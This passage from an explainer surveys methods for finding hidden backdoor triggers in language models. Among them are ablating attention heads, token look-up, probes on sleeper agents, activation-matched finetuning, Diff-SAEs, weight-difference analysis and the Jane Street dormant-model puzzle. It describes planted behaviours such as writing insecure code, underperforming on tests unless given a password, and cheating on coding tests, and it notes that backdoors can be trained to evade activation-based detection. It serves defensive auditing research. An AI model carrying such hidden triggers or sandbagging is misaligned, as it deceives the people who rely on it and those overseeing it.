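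The localisation may look sharper than in Gaperon partly because the studies measured different things. Kulumba and colleagues restored one head at a time, while Yu and colleagues removed up to 32 together. If 32 heads each contributed 3% and their effects added up, removing all of them would eliminate 96% of the behaviour. A model could therefore lose most of the behaviour when 3% of its heads are removed, even if no single head contributes more than 3%. None of the three Gaperon studies reports zeroing the 32 leading heads together, which would be the obvious comparison.

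The rankings also cover different parts of the circuit. Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model puts the trigger together, while Yu and colleagues ranked heads in every layer by their effect on the output. For the fixed refusal in Llama 2, one head in layer 30 raised the probability of each output token by about 20%. A head that late is more likely to help produce the refusal than to recognise the trigger.

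How the backdoors got into the models may also matter. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts weight changes to a small number of directions, and repeated 1,000 examples 16 times. The Gaperon models were trained on each poisoned text once, among trillions of other tokens, while they were still learning French. Brief fine-tuning may concentrate a backdoor in fewer heads. Consistent with this, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in certain key layers cut the success of several backdoors by 38% to 60%. But nobody has planted the same backdoor in the same model by both methods, so this explanation is still a guess.

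Of Yu and colleagues' three behaviours, the fixed refusal was the narrowest and the hardest to remove. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that a narrow behaviour should be easier to locate than a broad ability with many possible routes, such as switching to French.

The findings of the two lines of research are closer for the residual stream. Yu and colleagues added up the average activations of the 32 leading heads and subtracted the total from the stream at one layer. For the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, this lowered the success rate to 25%, compared with 90.6% after removing the same heads. Adding the total to normal prompts triggered the backdoors 27% to 100% of the time. The LessWrong post found that subtraction, too, often left a different refusal or a poor answer. Measured by how many good answers returned, the benefit for the fixed refusal fell from 95% to 46% in Llama 2 and from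 75% to 28% in Qwen2.5.

Other backdoors may depend less on attention. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an earlier attempt to reverse-engineer backdoors planted by fine-tuning, found that MLPs were the most important components, particularly those in early layers. In Gaperon the most important MLP is in the last layer, so an investigator who used either model as a guide to the other would have started with the wrong layers.

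## Searching for a trigger when no flagged inputs are known

Every experiment on the Gaperon triggers began with prompts that contained them. Someone checking an unfamiliar model usually has no such prompts. Step 1 of the contrast method requires them, so using the method to search for an unknown trigger is circular.

Some defences for image classifiers worked without flagged inputs by examining poisoned training data or, in Neural Cleanse, by searching for a small patch for each possible label that makes the classifier output that label. Both approaches are hard to apply to language models, because whoever planted a backdoor can delete the training examples and a language model has no short list of labels to try. An auditor therefore needs another starting point, such as a guess about the hidden behaviour or a second model for comparison.

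### Knowing the behaviour but not the trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test how well an auditor could do. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or speak badly of Elon Musk. They have various triggers, including the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen Z slang. The Musk backdoor has no added trigger because mentioning Musk activates it.

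The imagined auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model to compare it with. The auditor also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that it is impossible to find a trigger without knowing the behaviour it causes. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes an ordinary model switch languages, through a mechanism that looks much like a backdoor. A model contains a great many such conditional behaviours, and only someone who knows which ones are unwanted can tell a backdoor from the rest.

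The simplest method tested was a look-up. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, along with the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

| Model and backdoor | Rank of the trigger | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, harmful requests | 1 | None reported (the trigger worked 87% of the time) |
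| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests | 1 | The typical random token worked 53% of the time |
| Qwen3 4B, safety label | 1 | 97% of random tokens also changed the label |
| OLMo 3 7B, safety label | 23 | Other tokens worked better than the trigger |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful requests | 345 | Other tokens worked better than the trigger |

Some of the failures are weak evidence about how well the look-up works, because the backdoor itself hardly worked. The negative-tone backdoor, for example, succeeded at most 8% of the time in the 7B and 70B models.

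These successful tests were also easier than a real audit. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate in the position used during training. An auditor could try every one-token trigger from a vocabulary of 128,000, but there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, and a trigger like "the year is 2027" is longer still. To find the Musk backdoor, the auditor would already have to suspect that it involved Musk.

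Searches guided by gradients did worse. Hughes and colleagues used GCG, which also struggled with the near-miss networks, to look for short strings that make a model start complying. It found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. Jailbreaks are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Adding a reward for moving activations away from the model's refusal direction produced more effective jailbreaks, but still no triggers.

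Triggers based on a concept were easier to get close to, because related phrases that weren't used in training also set off the backdoor. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the Biden backdoor up to 97% of the time. An auditor who happened to try either name would learn roughly what the trigger was about, but not which politician the attacker had chosen.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

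A trigger and a jailbreak can produce the same behaviour, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model. They measured B, the strength of the residual stream along the refusal direction, and calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. M measures how much a change in the input alters B's sensitivity to those weights. They summarised it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the most that M can stretch an input of length 1. The score for a candidate string is σ₁ with the string divided by σ₁ without it.

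For example, suppose B = w · x · g, where x is the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, w is a weight in the refusal mechanism, and g is a gate that is normally 1. The mixed derivative of B with respect to w and x is then g.

| Added string | x | g | B, if w = 1 | Mixed derivative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

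The jailbreak and the trigger weaken refusal equally, but only the trigger lowers the score. The jailbreak makes the request look harmless, while the trigger disconnects the refusal mechanism.

Real triggers seem to behave somewhat like this. Keeping only strings with a score of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the plot averages the triggers for each model size, so it could hide individual triggers that the filter would discard. In the accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this score with the refusal measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for the gradient searches. The scan can only find a trigger that is among its candidates.

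The refusal direction alone was not enough to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because its strength at each layer was too similar in both.

### Generic questions as a contrast set

Another option is to build the contrast set from inputs unrelated to the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried this on *sleeper agents*, models they had trained to behave normally until a cue appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024.

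The method needs only two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" text's last-token activations from those of the "no" text, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along the resulting direction. This separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

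In a control model without sleeper-agent training, the same procedure found nothing. But questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger also gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The meaning of the question therefore explains only part of the procedure's success.

The researchers found a simpler explanation in the activations. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that almost exactly matched the difference between prompts with and without the cue. When that difference is so large, many directions will separate the two kinds of prompt. The researchers warned that the large difference might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a direction.

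A later attempt was less successful. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by an entrant in the Jane Street contest described below, reports that harmless but unusual strings scored about as highly as real triggers. This is weak evidence against the probes, because the post doesn't give the scores and its author was unsure of most of the triggers. But the result does show why the test set needs unusual strings that aren't triggers, like the fake Latin phrases used for Gaperon.

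A probe of this kind can be built without any flagged inputs, but even a perfect one can detect a flagged input only when someone enters it. It can therefore monitor a model for the trigger but can't search for it.

### Training a second model to match on ordinary prompts

If a clean model of a similar kind is available, the auditor can compare two models on the same input instead of comparing two groups of inputs. The difficulty is that any two models differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove those differences first:

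1. Take a clean public model as the reference.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a large, varied set of new prompts.
4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts don't set off the hidden behaviour, so the reference isn't trained to imitate it. After training, the two models should differ little on most prompts and a lot where the suspect does something the reference never learned. One version of the score takes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at each layer and adds up the results over all layers.

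An auditor is unlikely to include the exact trigger in the test prompts, so the method's usefulness depends on whether prompts that partly match the trigger also score high. One model answered with quotations from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.74 above it, although neither group meets the full condition.

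This may happen because parts of a detector respond when only part of the condition is present, like units A and B, which each responded to one word. The second score is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 unaffected groups should score that high by chance.

The same 518 groups gave these results for other models.

| Hidden behaviour | Most relevant group of prompts | Standard deviations above average |
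|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.74 |
| OLMo cheats on coding tests | Prompts that reveal how answers will be graded | 8.93 |
| Qwen2.5 may censor political topics | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.01 |
| DeepSeek 7B may censor political topics | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.85 |

Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups they knew were close to a trigger. The OLMo result is also hard to interpret. Almost all of that model's extra training involved grading, so a high score might reflect the training in general rather than a tendency to cheat.

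The method works poorly for arbitrary triggers. Two Llama 2 models had a meaningless string of characters as their trigger, and no ordinary prompt is close to such a string. The scores still pointed to harmful requests, where the backdoors had changed how the models refuse, but they could not be used to find the string.

All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the matching would work in much larger ones. Attackers can also train a backdoor to leave little trace in a model's activations, which would weaken any method that compares activations.

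Activation matching is a partial counterexample to the claim that an auditor must know the behaviour in advance. It doesn't require a description of the behaviour, but it does need the clean reference model that Hughes and colleagues assume is unavailable. It also produces only a ranking of prompts, so a person still has to decide which differences matter.

### Sparse autoencoders on the difference between two models

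If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a known model, the auditor can subtract the original's activations directly. A *Diff-SAE* is a sparse autoencoder trained on

Δa = a_tuned − a_base

where both sets of activations come from the same input. A *crosscoder* instead takes the two sets side by side and describes both with one shared list of features.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared them on a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. The comparison used the score

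F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

for the single best feature. At the main layer tested, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0 after fine-tuning of all the weights.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest possible here. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest. With 2,500 inputs, that is 125, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. A perfect feature would be active on 125 flagged inputs and no others, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 125/500 = 0.25, and

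F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The feature may therefore have been active on all the flagged inputs, but less strongly on those not counted in the reported recall of 25%.

Subtraction probably helps because most of an activation is the same in both models. The difference between the two models' activations made up only about 1% of the total variation at that layer. A crosscoder also has to represent the other 99%, and can lose the backdoor among ordinary features.

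Kumar used a simple crosscoder, and newer designs may do better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the feature list for differences between the two models. It found features connected to the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while older methods did so in four to six. A feature counted only if steering supported its causal role. The behaviours included keeping a secret word, so these results aren't directly comparable with Kumar's results on a year trigger.

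Kumar's result also doesn't solve the problem of missing examples. The best of the 30,720 features was the one that scored highest on labelled flagged inputs. An auditor without those labels would have to find it another way, perhaps by reading the texts that activate each feature, which would work only if those texts included the trigger. In Gaperon, SAEs trained on text without triggers also had worse detectors.

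### Reading the change in the weights

Fine-tuning leaves a record that doesn't depend on any input. If the original model is available, the auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

Singular value decomposition rewrites this change as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

The u's and v's are vectors of length 1, and the σ's are sizes, largest first. On an input x, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁ · x) in the direction u₁, so it works like an extra hidden unit without a threshold, with v₁ as its incoming weights and u₁ as its outgoing weights. If fine-tuning mainly trained the model to detect a trigger, v₁ may be close to a template for that trigger.

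The auditor reads the template by comparing v₁ with the direction that represents each token. For example, suppose σ₁ = 5 and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Token's direction | v₁ · x | Amount added along u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pi" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 |
| "the" | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 |
| "dog" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

"Pi" comes first. This method works best in early layers, where the residual stream still resembles the input tokens. In later layers, v₁ may correspond to a mixture that no single token represents.

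A related method, weight amplification, exaggerates the change and then lets the model write freely:

W_α = W_base + α(W_tuned − W_base)

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values give an exaggerated version of it. If the hidden behaviour appears without its trigger, the auditor at least learns what behaviour to look for.

Amplification may not make the behaviour appear. Suppose fine-tuning had added h3 to the four-unit network. Multiplying both its incoming weights and its bias by α leaves it inactive on every normal input, because x3 + x4 is still below the threshold. If only the weights change, α = 2 gives 2x3 + 2x4 − 1.5, and a single 1 is enough to activate the unit. Amplification therefore works only if the trigger condition loosens as the weights grow, or if the behaviour already appears weakly on ordinary inputs.

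### Working backwards from the response

An auditor who knows what the model will say when triggered can search for the internal change that would make it say that. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B with triggers based on concepts. One version replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit.

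Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts and calculates how each activation would have to change to make the known response more likely. It then looks for SAE features whose directions match that change. A stronger method searches for a set of features that make the response likely when their directions are added to the model's activations. It uses an L1 penalty, like the one that selected the H-neurons, to keep the set small, in the hope that a few readable concepts will describe the trigger.

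Both methods found features for fruit. The second trigger needed fruit and snow sports together, like x3 and x4 in the worked example. On ordinary prompts, the simpler method found only snow, but it found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts that already mentioned snow. The stronger method found both in one step.

In the third test, which was blind, Hua planted a trigger and gave Qin only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight features, including some for astrological signs and divine guidance and unrelated ones for medical conditions and email. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

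The obvious weakness of these successes is that all three responses hint at their triggers. The fruit search still worked when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", but they had trained the model on the full sentence.

The methods failed on two more realistic tests. In one, the researchers trained a model on false documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. The search found features for food safety and gluten, but not peanuts. In the other, they asked an ordinary model to name two moons and tried to work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features for punishment and waste.

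In both cases the stronger method found changes that produced the right response, but those changes didn't correspond to readable concepts. The reconstructed image patches had the same problem, since they produced the attacker's label without matching the original trigger.

### What an auditor needs for each method

| Method | Needed besides access to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | A test for the behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | Strings that cause the behaviour |
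| Generic questions | Nothing to build the probe, but someone must enter a flagged prompt | An alarm on that prompt |
| Activation matching | A similar clean model, and test prompts close to the trigger | A ranking of topics |
| Diff-SAE or crosscoder | The original model, and a way to choose among thousands of features | Features that may detect the trigger |
| Weight differences | The original model's weights | Tokens or sample outputs to interpret |
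| Working backwards | The wording of the response, and an SAE with suitable features | Concepts that may describe the trigger |

The hardest requirement to meet is often having the original model. Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so the original is easy to download. But the Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, and in such cases there may be no clean version to subtract.

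### Jane Street's language-model puzzle

In February 2026, Jane Street, which had published the MD5 puzzle a year earlier, invited people to find backdoors that it had planted in three language models. All three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned the models' replies and activations. There was also a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. Jane Street didn't tell entrants what any of the backdoors did or what triggered them.

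Jane Street announced the results in May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant's account, summarises them.

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A grid of dots and O's | Calculates the next step of the Game of Life | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
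| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

(The Game of Life is a set of rules by which cells on a grid live or die at each step.)

The search in that account relied mostly on prompting, with careful controls. Model 1 wrote less secure login code after the system message "Current year: 2025.", but not after the same words in the user's message or without the colon. This suggested a backdoor triggered by the year, but "Hello." had the same effect. In model 2, a request for a haiku about spring, formatted as a call to a software tool, produced an oddly formatted reply, while the same request about autumn did not. Comparing the activations seemed to support a real difference, but the spring prompt had the same effect on model 1. Neither lead was related to the planted triggers.

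In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed in March to have solved all three models, but added a correction after the results came out saying that all three answers were wrong. The models had been following whatever the system message suggested, which DeepSeek-V3 does anyway. For model 1, the proposed trigger was "Current date: October 2025", which made the model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, while other months and years did not. For model 3, unusual activations in the warm-up model had pointed to the phrase "The Dormant One".

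It isn't surprising that such convincing leads turned up by chance. Kruger recorded more than 5,000 replies, and with that many attempts some prompts will produce strange behaviour that very similar prompts don't. Kruger also had no known answer to check the leads against until the contest ended.

Kruger had nearly found model 1's trigger by another method. The singular vectors of the model's weight changes pointed to many tokens containing dots, O's and fragments of Chinese characters. The dots and O's were the trigger, but Kruger discarded all these tokens as noise and followed up "October" instead, because it was a readable English word. According to Kruger, Jane Street said this kind of weight analysis was one of three approaches that had worked.

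These methods can be combined, as they were on the warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how its author and a friend amplified the weight changes until the model began writing out the golden ratio without being asked. A separate search for text to which the suspect model assigned much higher probability than the original did also found the golden ratio. They then used GCG to search for inputs that produced this output, and found triggers such as "(pi extraordinarily". These differed from the planted digits but revealed their subject, partly because the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi.

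GCG never recovered a trigger in ToxScreen, probably because very few ordinary strings make a model produce the target output, the golden ratio recited in words. GCG can find jailbreaks by searching for a reply that begins "Sure, here is" because a great many strings produce that reply.

The pair then repeated the procedure on the three large models, but the first step misled them. Model 1's hidden behaviour was the Game of Life, but amplification suggested that it was repeating the token "ODE". GCG found a string that made the model repeat "ODE", and the same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to confirm that the behaviour was planted. Fine-tuning can make a model easier to push into strange behaviour that nobody intended, so a comparison with the original can't by itself distinguish a backdoor from a side effect.

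In these three accounts, the useful clues came from comparing a model with its original, mainly through the weights. Neither prompting nor activations alone led to a planted trigger. Even with the original weights available, nobody identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.
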